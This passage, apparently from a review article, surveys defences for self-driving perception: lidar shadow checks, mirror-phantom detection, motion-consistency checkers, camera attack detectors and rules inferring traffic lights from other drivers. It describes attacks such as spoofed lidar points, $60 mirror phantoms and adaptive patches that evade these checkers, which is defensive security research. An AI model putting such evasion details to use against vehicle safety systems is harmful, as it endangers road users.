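The checker also has a short range. Lidar points spread out with distance, so a 2-by-2-metre patch of ground has about 860 points at 5 to 10 metres but fewer than 300 at 10 to 15 metres. Beyond 10 metres, 200 faked points could replace enough real ones to leave a convincing gap. A car at 30 mph covers 10 metres in about three-quarters of a second.

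### Attacks aimed at the checker

If a car trusts only objects with shadows, an attacker can try to make it ignore a real object by putting false points in that object's shadow. Because one well-placed point is enough to raise an alarm, Hau and colleagues gave Shadow-Catcher a second stage so that an alarm doesn't automatically remove the object. This stage counts the clusters of points in the shadow and measures their density. A fake object's shadow usually contains several dense clusters of ground points, while the shadow of a real object under attack is mostly empty. The second stage distinguished fake objects from real ones with about 96% accuracy.

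The team then calculated how many points an attacker with full knowledge of the checker would need to fake to make a real object look like a ghost. The attacker would need at least 200 if the object's shadow contained no clusters, as was the case for 86% of the real shadows. The team assumed an attacker could fake at most 200 points, so the safety margin is thin, and shadows that already contain some clusters might need fewer.

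CARLO, an earlier lidar check from *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), has no such second stage. It rejects an object if too many laser pulses seem to have passed through it. The 2021 security analysis found that false points behind a real car could make CARLO reject the car, and that this worked over 40% of the time at 50 metres. Those points would have been much less dangerous without the checker.

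The same analysis tested false points placed in line with a real vehicle. False points behind a real car fall in the gap the car already leaves in the lidar data, so they can look physically normal. None of the lidar defences the analysis considered could stop this attack.

Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses or give them a recognisable pattern, which makes false echoes harder to produce. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (2024) reports that attacks could still succeed more than 35% of the time against sensors with varied timing. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes attacks that flood the sensor with pulses, and finds the resulting points statistically indistinguishable from real ones in the finished point cloud. Shadow-Catcher has only that point cloud and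 the detector's boxes to work with.

### Phantoms in a mirror

Mirrors can create a lidar phantom without any false pulses. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used ordinary mirrors, costing about $60 in total, to reflect the lidar's own pulses onto a real object and back. The lidar calculates positions as if light travels in a straight line, so it placed the object behind the mirror. In tests at 8 km/h, a real vehicle running Autoware stopped for a phantom that its software had labelled a vehicle with 74% confidence.

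*MirrorGuard* (Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues, November 2026) tested older defences on recordings of this attack. Shadow-Catcher couldn't separate the phantoms from real vehicles, and CARLO missed all 191 of them. This is probably because the mirror blocks pulses from reaching the ground behind it, and the reflection of a real object includes the gap behind that object. The phantom therefore has the trace that Shadow-Catcher tests for.

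MirrorGuard, the team's own defence, instead searches for flat, bright surfaces with objects apparently behind them, since lidar can't measure anything directly through an opaque board. It also checks for dimness, because light that reflects off the mirror twice loses strength. The recorded phantoms were only 14% to 17% as bright as other surfaces at the same distance. On nine recordings, MirrorGuard removed 96.3% of the phantom's points and only 483 of 22.9 million others. When the team made the phantom about twice as bright, to imitate an attacker who knew about the dimness test, MirrorGuard still removed 89% of its points.

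All nine recordings come from one site, with the vehicle moving at about 8 km/h. MirrorGuard also adds a delay, because it holds back points from the direction of a suspected mirror until it has processed several scans. In simulation, those points reached the driving software 0.73 seconds late, during which a car at 20 km/h travels about 4 metres. The delay could matter if the suspected mirror were a shop window and the points came from a real person. Bouferroum and colleagues say glass buildings and wet roads still need a dedicated test.

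A lack of heat may also reveal a faked vehicle. Yahia and colleagues pointed a thermal camera where the lidar reported a vehicle and found nothing warmer than the ground. Hot weather, rain and dirt on the lens weaken this test, and a real parked car that had cooled to the temperature of the street would presumably be mistaken for a fake.

### Physical traces compared with knowledge of the road

Physical traces are usually harder to fake than context. An attacker can make a false stop sign fit its surroundings just by choosing a junction, while giving a ghost pedestrian a convincing shadow requires control over hundreds of laser measurements. But this gets easier as equipment improves. Hau and colleagues cite attacks that faked 10 points in 2017, 100 in 2019 and 200 in 2020. The attacks with mirrors needed no electronics.

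An attacker can also build a solid fake, such as a board cut and painted to look like a stop sign, which has a normal surface, reflects light as paint does and casts a lidar shadow. This hardly matters for obstacles, since a car should avoid a solid dummy in its lane too, but it matters a great deal for signs. A stop sign's authority comes from the body that put it up, and a system can't tell who that was from any physical trace.

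Physical checks are much better with objects that are strange but real, because an elephant on a highway or a woman in a motorised wheelchair chasing a duck still casts a lidar shadow. The real objects that fail are mostly ordinary ones in awkward positions. Hau and colleagues examined 607 objects in 120 KITTI scenes by hand and could identify a shadow for 98.3% of them, but for only 41 of the 45 pedestrians. A person standing in front of a van, for example, has no separate shadow, because the van fills the space where it would be. The team considers such errors less serious because the checker will still accept the van, but that is less reassuring if the person is several metres closer to the car than the van is. GhostBusters could have similar trouble with electronic speed-limit signs, which emit light, and with real signs fixed flat against a wall.

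A shadow also doesn't show what an object is. The bins that Apollo mistook for pedestrians were solid, so they would have passed Shadow-Catcher's test.

Shadows in lidar data can reveal objects that the perception system has missed, because an object hidden from the detector still blocks laser pulses and leaves a gap. *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes a method that searches for unexplained gaps and then looks for the object causing them. Mirrors can defeat this method. In one of Yahia and colleagues' experiments, a mirror in front of a traffic cone replaced the cone's points with reflections of other surfaces, and Autoware marked the space as free.

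## Checking whether an object moves like its label

A detector labels an object by its appearance, but the object's movement over the next second or so is also evidence of what it is. As a car drives along a street, a pedestrian on the pavement moves towards the edge of the camera picture and gets larger in it, while the vehicle in front stays near the middle at about the same size. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) describes a checker called PercepGuard that uses such differences. It doesn't need lidar, and unlike a check on which objects belong together, it can test an object that is alone in the picture.

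### Inferring the class from the boxes

In each video frame, the detector draws a bounding box, an upright rectangle, around every object it reports. A tracker links the boxes that belong to the same object. PercepGuard reduces each box to four numbers,

*b* = (*x*, *y*, *h*, *w*),

where *x* and *y* give the position of the box's centre, and *h* and *w* its height and width. A recurrent neural network, which reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a running summary, then processes the boxes in order. It receives neither the picture nor the detector's label. From the summary it computes a confidence for each class, and PercepGuard raises an alarm if the most likely class differs from the label.

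Suppose a detector labels a woman on the pavement "car". With invented confidences, the check might go as follows:

1. The first box is about three times as tall as it is wide and lies to the right of centre. On that evidence the network gives "person" 70% and "car" 10%.
2. Over the next four frames the box grows and slides towards the right-hand edge, as the box of someone walking beside the road would. Confidence in "person" rises to 95%.
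3. The network's class is "person" and the detector's label is "car", so PercepGuard raises an alarm.

This check doesn't depend on why the label is wrong. A sticker, a projector or an ordinary mistake would all produce the same disagreement between the object's label and its motion, whereas many defences are designed to detect the traces of one kind of attack.

Man and colleagues found that four or five frames were enough, which they said would take 0.17 seconds with a camera recording 30 frames a second. But their driving videos had only five frames a second, so five frames covered most of a second. At 30 frames a second, five frames would show much less movement, and the network might have to rely more on the shape of the boxes.

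The check also needs an unbroken track. The Uber software involved in the Tempe crash discarded an object's history whenever its label changed, which would have left PercepGuard with little tracking history to check.

### The original tests

The team trained and tested the network on BDD100K, a collection of American driving videos, with five classes: bikes, buses, cars, pedestrians and trucks. Without an attack, the network inferred the wrong class 5% of the time, and each error would be a false alarm. At that false alarm rate, precision in the running example stayed below 2%. Man and colleagues recommend that the planner treat an alarm as a sign of an anomaly, not as an instruction to ignore the object.

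Normal movement also depends on the place. Pedestrians in the American videos appear more often on the right, and the team advises against using the same network unchanged in the UK. When they trained it on simulated driving and tested it on the real videos, the false alarm rate rose to 17%.

The main attack test used patches of digital noise to make the detector label a car "person". An adaptive version also tried to change the bounding boxes so that PercepGuard would infer "person" too. The images were 416 by 416 pixels.

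| Patch size in pixels | Detection rate, ordinary attack | Detection rate, adaptive attack | Adaptive attacks that fooled both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 99.6% | 98.7% | 0.9% |
| 40 × 40 | 100% | 90.3% | 7.8% |
| 60 × 60 | 100% | 85.7% | 12.6% |

This is a much better result than the context-profile checker achieved against adaptive attackers, but those attackers could alter the whole picture. The attacks here were limited to patches, the largest of which would cover the back of most cars in the videos. When Man and colleagues let the attacker change everything except the sky, PercepGuard's detection rate fell to 42%.

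The adaptive attack works because the boxes show movement only relative to the camera. A car driving ahead at the same speed as the camera car hardly moves in the picture, and neither does a pedestrian in front of the camera car when it has stopped. An attacker can therefore make the leading car pass for a pedestrian by making its box tall and narrow. Data on the camera car's speed would expose the attack, because a pedestrian can't keep pace with a car going 30 mph.

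Man and colleagues added that speed, and the object's speed relative to the car, in a test on simulated driving. The detection rate against adaptive attacks with the largest patch was 99.4%. It fell to 85.3% if the attacker could also falsify the speed sensor, and to 72.7% if the attacker controlled the lidar as well, which is lower than the rate without any speed data. The team considers such a coordinated attack extremely difficult.

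The paper's summary gives a false alarm rate of 5% and a detection rate of 99% against adaptive attacks, but these figures come from different tests. The 99% was measured on the simulated data with speeds included, where the false alarm rate was about 8%.

The team also drove behind a pickup truck with a 40-inch screen on its back, or used a projector, to make a detector report a person or a stop sign. PercepGuard flagged 43 of the 45 attacks, including all the adaptive ones. In the two it missed, both vehicles were moving at 2 mph, a normal speed for a pedestrian. The noise patches in these drives matched the smallest size in the table, so the result is weak evidence about larger ones.

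### Separate sensors and corrected labels

PercepGuard's basic version takes both the label and the movement from the camera, so one patch can alter both. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) applies the same kind of check to disguised boats but takes the movement from an independent sensor, so an attacker would have to change how the boat actually moves to make it match the label. The attack patches tested on the hulls hid boats from the detector but didn't change their labels, so missed objects may be the more basic problem there, and a check on labels can't catch them.

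Another design corrects the label as well as doubting it. *Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) computes one set of class probabilities from appearance, *P*ₐ, and another from movement, *P*ₘ. It measures the conflict between them as

*E* = KL(*P*ₘ ‖ *P*ₐ) + KL(*P*ₐ ‖ *P*ₘ),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If *E* is above a threshold, the system uses the label that the movement suggests. It also uses the rapid jitter that physical attacks tend to cause in the boxes and that other systems usually discard as noise.

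On nuScenes this method corrected 92.1% of labels, but only 72.4% when the attacker adapted to it. The correction could do harm when an object's movement is misleading, as with a person on an electric scooter who moves like a vehicle.

### Lidar objects with no past

A ghost object that an attacker creates with false laser echoes has a different weakness: if it appears suddenly, nothing in the earlier scans accounts for it. You, Hau and Demetriou (2021), in *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, use this in a checker called 3D-TC2. Hau and Demetriou had worked on Shadow-Catcher, which looks for the gap behind an object in a single scan. 3D-TC2 compares scans over time:

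1. A network called MotionNet reads the previous 20 scans and predicts the next one as a map from above, divided into small cells. It labels each cell vehicle, bike, pedestrian, other or background.
2. An object detector processes the new scan separately. 3D-TC2 flattens each box it reports onto the same map.
3. The checker counts the predicted labels in the cells under the box. If the most common one differs from the detector's label, it raises an alarm.

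If a ghost car appears on an empty road, most of the cells under its box carry the label "background", and the check fails.

You et al. added one fake object to each of 362 nuScenes frames, 5 to 8 metres ahead of the car, and tested two detectors. The table gives the share of successful fakes that 3D-TC2 flagged.

| Fake object | With the PointPillars detector | With the SECOND detector |
|---|---|---|
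| Car | 98.6% | 98.3% |
| Pedestrian | 56.9% | 47.5% |
| Cyclist | 95.0% | 45.8% |

The paper's headline detection rate of 98% therefore applies only to cars. You et al. attribute this to MotionNet, which is much worse at recognising pedestrians and cyclists. Even the 95% rate for cyclists is doubtful, because the check would probably have flagged most real cyclists too. In the boxes of real cyclists near the car, only about 1% of the cells had the right label.

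The other main figure for cars is a recall of 91%. Recall usually means the detection rate, but You and colleagues define it to cover genuine objects as well as fake ones. On that definition, roughly 8% or more of the real cars must have caused false alarms, because otherwise the combined figure would be closer to 98%.

The team gives the speed as 41 scans a second. They measured the time for the comparison, about 5 milliseconds, but took the networks' running times from other papers. The team also based this speed on the faster detector. With SECOND, which needs 50 milliseconds a scan, the same calculation gives about 18 scans a second, still enough for a lidar that scans ten times a second.

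All the fake objects lasted a single frame. An attacker who can keep a fake object in place for several scans would give it a history, and You and colleagues left that attack for future work. A real object, such as a child who runs out from behind a parked van, can also lack a history. Since the check is not perfect, the team advises that the car put safety first and avoid a collision.

### Later tests of PercepGuard

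Feng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Fight Fire with Fire*, tested PercepGuard on 147 attacked sequences in which a detector reported cars as pedestrians. PercepGuard's F1 score was 0.781, and three versions of their own defence scored 0.812 to 0.834. They had an interest in the outcome, and they say the test sequences were hard to build. Still, a checker with a 99% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate would score about 0.97 on equal numbers of attacked and normal sequences. They give only the combined score for PercepGuard, so the shortfall could come from missed attacks, false alarms or both. An F1 score of 0.781 is compatible with any detection rate above 64%.

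A more serious failure came from an attack that did not change the object's label. Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, showed that ordinary objects near a parked car could distort the box that a lidar detector drew around it. The car's reported position shifted by up to about a metre, and its reported heading changed erratically. The software that predicts other vehicles' paths then forecast that the parked car would pull out. In over half of 400 test cases, the planner suddenly braked, accelerated or changed lanes in response.

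PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 attacked scenes (1%), a lower rate than it had flagged normal objects in its original test. The label "car" was correct throughout, and the boxes still moved enough like a car's for the network to classify them as a car's. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar failure for drones that follow a person. An attack designed to look consistent cut PercepGuard's detection rate to 2.8%, which is below its published false alarm rate of 5% but above the 0.7% false alarm rate measured in the same test.

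Lou and colleagues had more success with a check on whether the reported turns were physically possible. A car can change its heading between two frames by at most

Δ*h* = *v* × Δ*t* × tan(*θ*) / *L*,

where *v* is its speed, Δ*t* the time between frames, *θ* the largest angle its front wheels can turn and *L* the distance between its axles. With their values of 1 radian and 2.5 metres, a car moving at 1 metre per second could turn about 18 degrees in half a second, so a car that suddenly faces the other way must be an error. The check flagged a scene if at least two frames broke the limit, and it caught 178 of the 400. All 400 were attacked scenes, so the test gives no false alarm rate.

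### Errors too small to change the class

A test of whether an object moves like a car has to accept every way a car might reasonably move, including braking, turning and pulling out of a parking space, so it misses errors that turn one of these movements into another. Man and colleagues measured how much error such a test tolerates, although they were testing something else. They altered the boxes directly to find the smallest change that would make PercepGuard choose another class. For over 87% of 181 sequences, the altered boxes overlapped the originals by 50% or less, measured as the shared area divided by the total area the two boxes cover.

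They present this as robustness, which it is against an attacker who wants to change the object's class. But it also means that many large position errors leave the class unchanged. If a box moves sideways without changing size, the overlap falls to 50% after a third of the box's width. For a car 1.8 metres wide seen from behind, that is 60 centimetres, which could be the difference between keeping to its lane and drifting out of it.

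Much smaller errors can cause a crash if they come at the wrong moment. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) searched for perception errors that look minor on standard measures but make a planner break a driving rule, such as by hitting another car. They tested two planners in five simulated traffic situations. Before the search, they adjusted the system until 100 random samples of a real detector's typical errors caused no collisions in any of the situations.

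The search began with the errors most likely to cause a crash. It hid one vehicle from the planner completely, then looked for the shortest gap in detection that still led to a collision. It then restored the missing detections a few at a time, often with a slight error in position or heading, and kept each change that improved the perception score as long as the planner still failed.

In one left turn across oncoming traffic, the planner failed even though the final sequence had 389 correct detections and only one miss. Position was off by 6 centimetres on average, and heading by about 2 degrees. The sequence scored 0.98 out of 1 on the nuScenes detection score, a standard measure that combines missed and false detections with errors in the boxes. Most of the harmful sequences scored higher than 99% of the real detector's results on ordinary driving data.

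A vehicle can crash despite a high score because the score weights all moments equally. The harmful errors were concentrated in the frames where the vehicles were close together, and they sometimes shifted a car's reported position step by step so that the tracker followed the error. Sadeghi and colleagues didn't test PercepGuard, but a car reported 6 centimetres from its true position still moves like a car. 3D-TC2 compares positions, but it requires only that most of the cells under a box match, so it would presumably accept the same error.

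How often such sequences occur on real roads is unknown. They seem fragile, since small random changes usually removed the collision. But they were fairly ordinary under a statistical model of the detector's errors, and Sadeghi and colleagues conclude that they can't show the total risk is below any given safety limit. A checker would be more likely to catch these sequences if it applied a stricter test to vehicles whose exact position determines whether a turn is safe.

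### Consistency across cameras and frames

PercepGuard and 3D-TC2 need a list of objects with labels and boxes. Some newer driving systems don't produce one, because a single network turns the sensor data directly into a planned path or into steering and braking. In *AD2*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) designed a detector for these systems, AD² (attack detection for autonomous driving), that works on the camera images themselves.

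AD² takes as input pictures from three cameras with overlapping views, at two successive moments. One network condenses each picture into 64 numbers, a second compares the three cameras with one another, and a third compares the two moments. AD² then classifies the input as normal or as one of three attacks on the cameras: blur of the kind that sound waves can cause by disturbing a camera's stabiliser, coloured stripes from electromagnetic interference, or digital noise that makes a detector report objects that aren't there.

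In simulation, a continuous blur attack of this kind lowered one driving system's score from 100 to 0.13. But the scores come from a single route and vary a lot, and the other system sometimes did better under attack than without one.

On 4,450 test samples AD² made no mistakes, and each check took 0.16 milliseconds on a graphics card. CyberDet, an older detector, had an accuracy of 98.1% and took 0.26 milliseconds. AD² raised no false alarms on the 1,780 normal samples, so by the rule of thumb used for GhostBusters, its false alarm rate could be as high as about 0.17%. At 20 checks a second, that rate would mean a false alarm about every 30 seconds. The samples also came from one simulated route, so they are less varied than their number suggests.

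The perfect score depends on the attacks being familiar. Sahu and colleagues trained AD² on the same three kinds of attack used in the test. They also tried an approach that learns only what normal pictures look like and flags anything unusual. It partly separated the blurred pictures from the normal ones, but it did not separate the other two kinds of attack. A fourth kind of attack might therefore get past AD², and nobody has tested this.

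Sahu and colleagues also assume that the attacker doesn't know about the detector. They argue that an adaptive attack would need extremely precise sound waves or interference, which background noise would disrupt. That may be true of the attacks that use sound or interference, but it is less convincing for the digital attack, which doesn't have to travel through the air.

It is also unclear how much AD² relies on consistency. CyberDet was designed for image classifiers and still caught nearly all the same attacks, so the distortion in the images may be enough to detect the attacks. A false object physically present in the scene would be a harder test because it doesn't distort the cameras' signals. An image of a pedestrian projected onto the road, for example, would appear in every camera that covers the spot and remain in the next frame.

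## Inferring missed lights and obstacles from other drivers

Other drivers' behaviour can reveal what a car's own perception system has missed. If the driver ahead brakes at a crossing, there may be a pedestrian whom the cars behind cannot see. Afolabi, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues (2017), in *People as Sensors*, used this idea to fill in hidden parts of a car's map. They recorded five people in a driving simulator approaching a crossing where a pedestrian appeared half the time, and estimated how likely each pattern of speed and braking was with and without someone in the road. Bayes' rule then converts an observed pattern into a probability that the space ahead of that driver is occupied. Most of the checkers described so far need a reported object to test, but this method can also find objects that the perception system did not report.

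Keegan Kimbrell and three colleagues at the University of Texas at Dallas use logical rules for the same purpose in *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, published in January 2026. Under one rule, if a group of cars is crossing a junction in front of the autonomous car, the autonomous car's light must be red. Under another, if several cars change lane in the same place away from a junction, something is probably blocking the road.

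### From camera images to rules

The system works in five steps:

1. Six cameras cover the car's surroundings. A network combines their images into a map from above, 100 metres on each side, with the other vehicles marked.
2. A second network classifies each vehicle's behaviour as following its lane, changing lane to the left or right, or going straight on, left or right at a junction.
3. A clustering program groups vehicles that start the same manoeuvre close together within 20 seconds. Two vehicles are enough to make a group.
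4. A logic program takes these groups as facts, along with the positions of vehicles and junctions, and applies the rules.
5. If the result conflicts with the detector's report, the system changes the report.

A separate detector uses the front camera to determine whether a red light applies to the car, but the rules don't use its output. Besides the rule about cross traffic, another rule infers a red light when the first vehicle in the queue ahead has stopped at the junction.

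These are default rules, which hold unless there is a known exception. Under the obstacle rule, if several cars change lane in the same place, the system assumes that something is blocking the lane, unless there is a junction nearby. Junctions are an exception because drivers often change lane before a turn. *AUTO-DISCERN*, from the same university, gives the example that a fast-moving car normally has a driver inside. Robotaxis are now an exception, which an engineer can add without rewriting the default.

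The program assumes an exception is absent unless it can prove otherwise, which logicians call negation as failure. This lets it draw conclusions from incomplete information. But if the perception system misses a junction, the program will treat ordinary lane changes before a turn as evidence of an obstacle. It will make the same mistake with any exception nobody has written down. Several cars may also change lane because their lane is ending or a lorry is slow, but the team discusses only junctions as an alternative explanation.

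### Traffic lights in four simulated towns

The team tested the rules on recordings from the CARLA simulator, with 100 or 200 other vehicles in each town. In the table, "combined" means the detector with the rules added. The false red rate is the share of frames without a red light in which the system reported one. This rate isn't in the paper, but it can be calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall.

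| Town, vehicles | Accuracy: detector → combined | Red lights caught: detector → combined | False red rate: detector → combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 100 | 48% → 95% (printed as 85%) | 14% → 99% | 10% → 10% |
| 1, 200 | 76% → 84% | 41% → 73% | 13% → 13% |
| 2, 100 | 24% → 67% | 5% → 66% | 9% → 31% |
| 2, 200 | 51% → 84% | 15% → 94% | 14% → 24% |
| 3, 100 | 41% → 55% | 5% → 63% | 13% → 56% |
| 3, 200 | 26% → 81% | 10% → 84% | 9% → 30% |
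| 4, 100 | 35% → 41% | 8% → 21% | 8% → 18% |
| 4, 200 | 63% → 69% | 12% → 32% | 13% → 13% |

The 85% accuracy in the first row must be a misprint. With the precision and recall in that row, the system would make about eight errors for every 100 red frames, so its accuracy would be at least 92%. *Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (Kimbrell, 2025), an earlier paper, gives the same precision and recall for this test with an accuracy of 95%, which fits.

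Accuracy rose in all eight recordings, but the detector alone was extremely weak. Kimbrell explains that the Town 1 recordings had a kind of bad weather missing from the detector's training data. In Towns 2 to 4, the detector reported a red light about as often when there wasn't one as when there was, so its reports were almost worthless. A program that always gave the more common answer for each recording would have matched or beaten the detector in seven of the eight. It would also have beaten the combined system in the three 100-vehicle recordings from Towns 2, 3 and 4.

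The rules caught many more red lights, but they also produced many false ones. The false red rate stayed the same in three recordings and rose in the other five. It never fell, presumably because the rules can only add red lights. Some errors may come from the 20-second window, since a group that crossed the junction before the lights changed could still count as cross traffic afterwards. A stopped car at the front of the queue is also ambiguous, because its driver may be waiting to turn or letting someone cross.

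Kimbrell and colleagues report that the rules alone are about 95% accurate, falling to 70% in the worst case. These figures cover only frames with a junction and at least one group of cars behaving alike, and they exclude the first few frames after a light turns green. In the 2025 paper, the rules got a perfect score on such frames in Town 1 with 200 vehicles, but the combined system still missed 27% of the red lights over the whole recording.

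### Calling the rules only when the detector is uncertain

A second version saves computing time by running the rules only when the detector's uncertainty is high. It distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise, such as rain blurring a familiar traffic light, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from things unlike the training data, such as an animal the network has never seen.

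To measure them, the team uses a network that outputs an amount of evidence for each class instead of a single confidence score. If *e* is the evidence for a class, α = *e* + 1, and *S* is the sum of α over all *C* classes, then

probability of a class = α / *S*

aleatoric uncertainty = −(highest class probability)

epistemic uncertainty = *C* / *S*.

Here is how this works for a light that is either red or not, with invented amounts of evidence:

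| Situation | Evidence for red | Evidence for not red | Probability of red | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 98 | 0 | 99% | −0.99 | 0.02 |
| Noisy view | 9 | 9 | 50% | −0.50 | 0.10 |
| Unfamiliar object | 0 | 0 | 50% | −0.50 | 1.00 |

A probability of 50% can mean that the evidence is evenly split or that there is no evidence, and only the epistemic measure distinguishes these cases.

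For traffic lights, the team added noise to the detector and used aleatoric uncertainty to trigger the rules. The share of red lights caught rose from 61% to 99% in Town 1, from 58% to 82% in Town 2, from 42% to 77% in Town 3 and from 79% to 94% in Town 5. Judging by the percentages, each recording seems to have had only 81 to 90 frames. If so, the rules added 78 correct red lights and no false ones, which is much better than the always-on version did in most towns. But only 56 of the frames had no red light, so there were few chances for false alarms. A program that always answered "red" would have been more accurate than the combined system in Towns 2 and 5.

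The trigger also had an advantage that it wouldn't have on the road. The team set its threshold as a percentage of the average uncertainty over the whole recording, which a car can't calculate while it is still driving. The added noise also favored the trigger, because it produced the kind of uncertainty that the trigger measures. When the detector is confident but wrong, the trigger never calls the rules, and adversarial inputs tend to cause such errors.

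### Stopped vehicles and unfamiliar animals

In four recordings from Town 3, a stopped vehicle blocked the road. The detector found it in 23% to 93% of frames, depending largely on whether other traffic hid it. The combined system found it in every frame.

A program that always answered "obstacle" would also have scored 100%, because every frame contained an obstacle. Every recording also contained the group lane change that triggers the rule. The recordings show that the rule can work when the detector's view is blocked, but they can't show how often drivers change lanes together for some other reason.

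A crash in Culver City, California, in January 2018 shows why the cue is useful. A fire truck was parked across a carpool lane, and the vehicle in front of a Tesla moved right to go around it. The Tesla stayed in the lane, according to NTSB's *Car with automated vehicle controls crashes into fire truck*. Fortune (2019) reported that the Tesla sped up and hit the truck at 31 mph. The lane change ahead was a useful warning, but the Texas rule requires a group of cars, so it would have needed an earlier lane change as well. Accepting a single lane change as evidence would presumably cause far more false alarms.

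The team then replaced the stopped vehicles with animals absent from the training data and used epistemic uncertainty as the trigger. The detector found none of the animals. The combined system found them in 29% of the relevant frames in Town 3 and 33% in Town 4, with no false alarms. These rates would fit 2 of 7 frames and 2 of 6, so they could be based on very few examples. It is also unclear how much other drivers' behavior contributed, because the team describes using the uncertainty value itself to identify the animals.

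Kimbrell and colleagues attribute the misses to the uncertainty estimate, which was too low in some frames to trigger the rules. A benchmark from the same university supports this explanation. *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification for Bird's Eye View Segmentation* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested how well several methods flagged a deer in CARLA when the network's training had included no deer. With a mapping network of the same design as Kimbrell's and a similar evidence-based method, the AUC was 0.62, only a little better than guessing. It rose to 0.89 when the network was trained to flag other unfamiliar animals, including horses and cows, and to 0.96 with the team's improved training method. But this training helps less when the new object is unlike the training examples, and a trigger for unfamiliar objects is most useful for things that nobody thought to include.

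### When the rules overrule a correct detector

When the rules and the detector disagree about a light, the system always favours the rules. That makes sense only if the rules are more accurate than the detector. Suppose the rules are right with probability *q* and the detector with probability *d*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree on a yes-or-no question, the chance that the rules are right is

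*q*(1 − *d*) / [*q*(1 − *d*) + *d*(1 − *q*)].

When rules that are 95% accurate disagree with a detector that is 48% accurate, as in the first Town 1 recording, the rules are right 95% of the time. If the detector is 99% accurate, the rules are right in only 16% of disagreements. The team's claim that its approach will "always show an improvement" therefore depends on having a poor detector.

In Town 3 with 100 vehicles, the rules caught about 61% of the red lights the detector had missed, but they also overturned about half of its correct reports that there was no red light. If the detector reported "no red light" 100,000 times and was wrong 100 times, rules like these would fix 61 of the errors and wrongly overturn about 49,000 correct reports. Each wrong reversal could make the car brake for a green light.

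Other researchers who draw inferences from drivers' behaviour are more cautious about overruling the car's sensors. Itkina, Mun and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors*, use that behaviour only for areas the sensors can't reach. They also account for the fact that the same behaviour can have several causes, since a driver may keep a steady speed in dense traffic or on an open road.

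*Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that replaces recorded light colours, but only when the evidence from vehicle movements passes a confidence threshold. It excludes cars turning right, which is legal on red at many American junctions, and never gives conflicting directions a green light together. Across more than 360,000 real scenarios, the apparent rate of red-light running fell from 15.7% to 2.9%. This is encouraging but partly circular, because the method chooses light colours to fit the same movements used to calculate that rate. In a simulation where the true colours were known, accuracy was above 96%. The method also uses movements from up to a second after each moment, which is fine for cleaning up recordings but would delay decisions in a moving car.

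### Empty roads and mistaken drivers

On an empty road there are no other drivers to observe, so the car has only its detector. On a night-time drive in heavy rain, the camera might therefore perform poorly when the rules have no traffic to check it against. The planner shouldn't treat the absence of an alarm as confirmation, because it could mean either that the traffic fits the reported light or that there is no traffic.

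Even when other cars are present, their behaviour is only a rough guide. In *Agent-Aware State Estimation in Autonomous Vehicles*, Parr, Khatri and colleagues (2021) tested the idea on 21 scenarios recorded by a real self-driving car, using probabilities instead of fixed rules. When they hid the traffic light completely, other vehicles' movements gave the right colour 74% of the time. When the light was visible, adding those movements raised accuracy only from 88.1% to 90.2%. The inference also lags behind the light. In one scenario, the light turned green at 2 seconds and the first driver reacted at 4 seconds.

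Other drivers can also be wrong. If two cars run a red light together, the system could infer that the light for the crossing road is red when it is green. Stopping would probably still be right, because cars are crossing. Reacting to lane changes is harder to justify when there is no serious obstacle, since two drivers swerving around a plastic bag would look the same as two swerving around a fallen motorcyclist. If a traffic signal has failed, drivers may take turns or follow a police officer, so cross traffic is no longer evidence of the light's state. Kimbrell and colleagues give a malfunctioning signal as one of their two motivating cases, but they tested only working signals, impairing the detector with bad weather or added noise.

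The simulator makes other drivers unusually reliable. According to *Traffic Manager*, CARLA's documentation for its automatic traffic, simulated cars get the light's true state from the simulator and stop for red or yellow. A user can make chosen cars ignore the lights, but the team doesn't report trying this. It would be a fairly easy way to find out how many drivers can ignore the lights before the rules fail.

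The rules also depend on the car's perception system for the positions and behaviour of other vehicles, so the same rain or dirt could disrupt both the light detector and its checker. Parr and colleagues suggest tracking the other vehicles with lidar or radar, which glare doesn't affect. Their test took vehicle positions from the dataset's labels, so the 74% doesn't account for the tracking errors a working car would make.

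## Language models that judge a written description of the scene

The rules about other drivers each cover a situation that an engineer thought of in advance. Two Tesla failures from 2021 would have been harder to anticipate. Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?* describes a Model 3 whose display showed traffic lights streaming towards it on a highway, at more than 80 mph. The car was following a truck carrying deactivated traffic lights, and it didn't brake. The other failure apparently involved the stop-sign billboard that Business Insider reported. Futurism's *Tesla Keeps “Slamming on the Brakes” When It Sees Stop Sign* says the car, also a Model 3, went from 35 mph to a full stop. Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder* adds that the billboard told drivers to stop for school buses.

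As with the projected signs, the labels were arguably correct both times. The mistake was treating the objects as signals that applied to the car. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, call such cases semantic anomalies, meaning familiar things in a combination that misleads the machine. They point out that common training datasets don't separate working traffic lights from ones that drivers should disregard, so a detector trained on them can't learn the difference.

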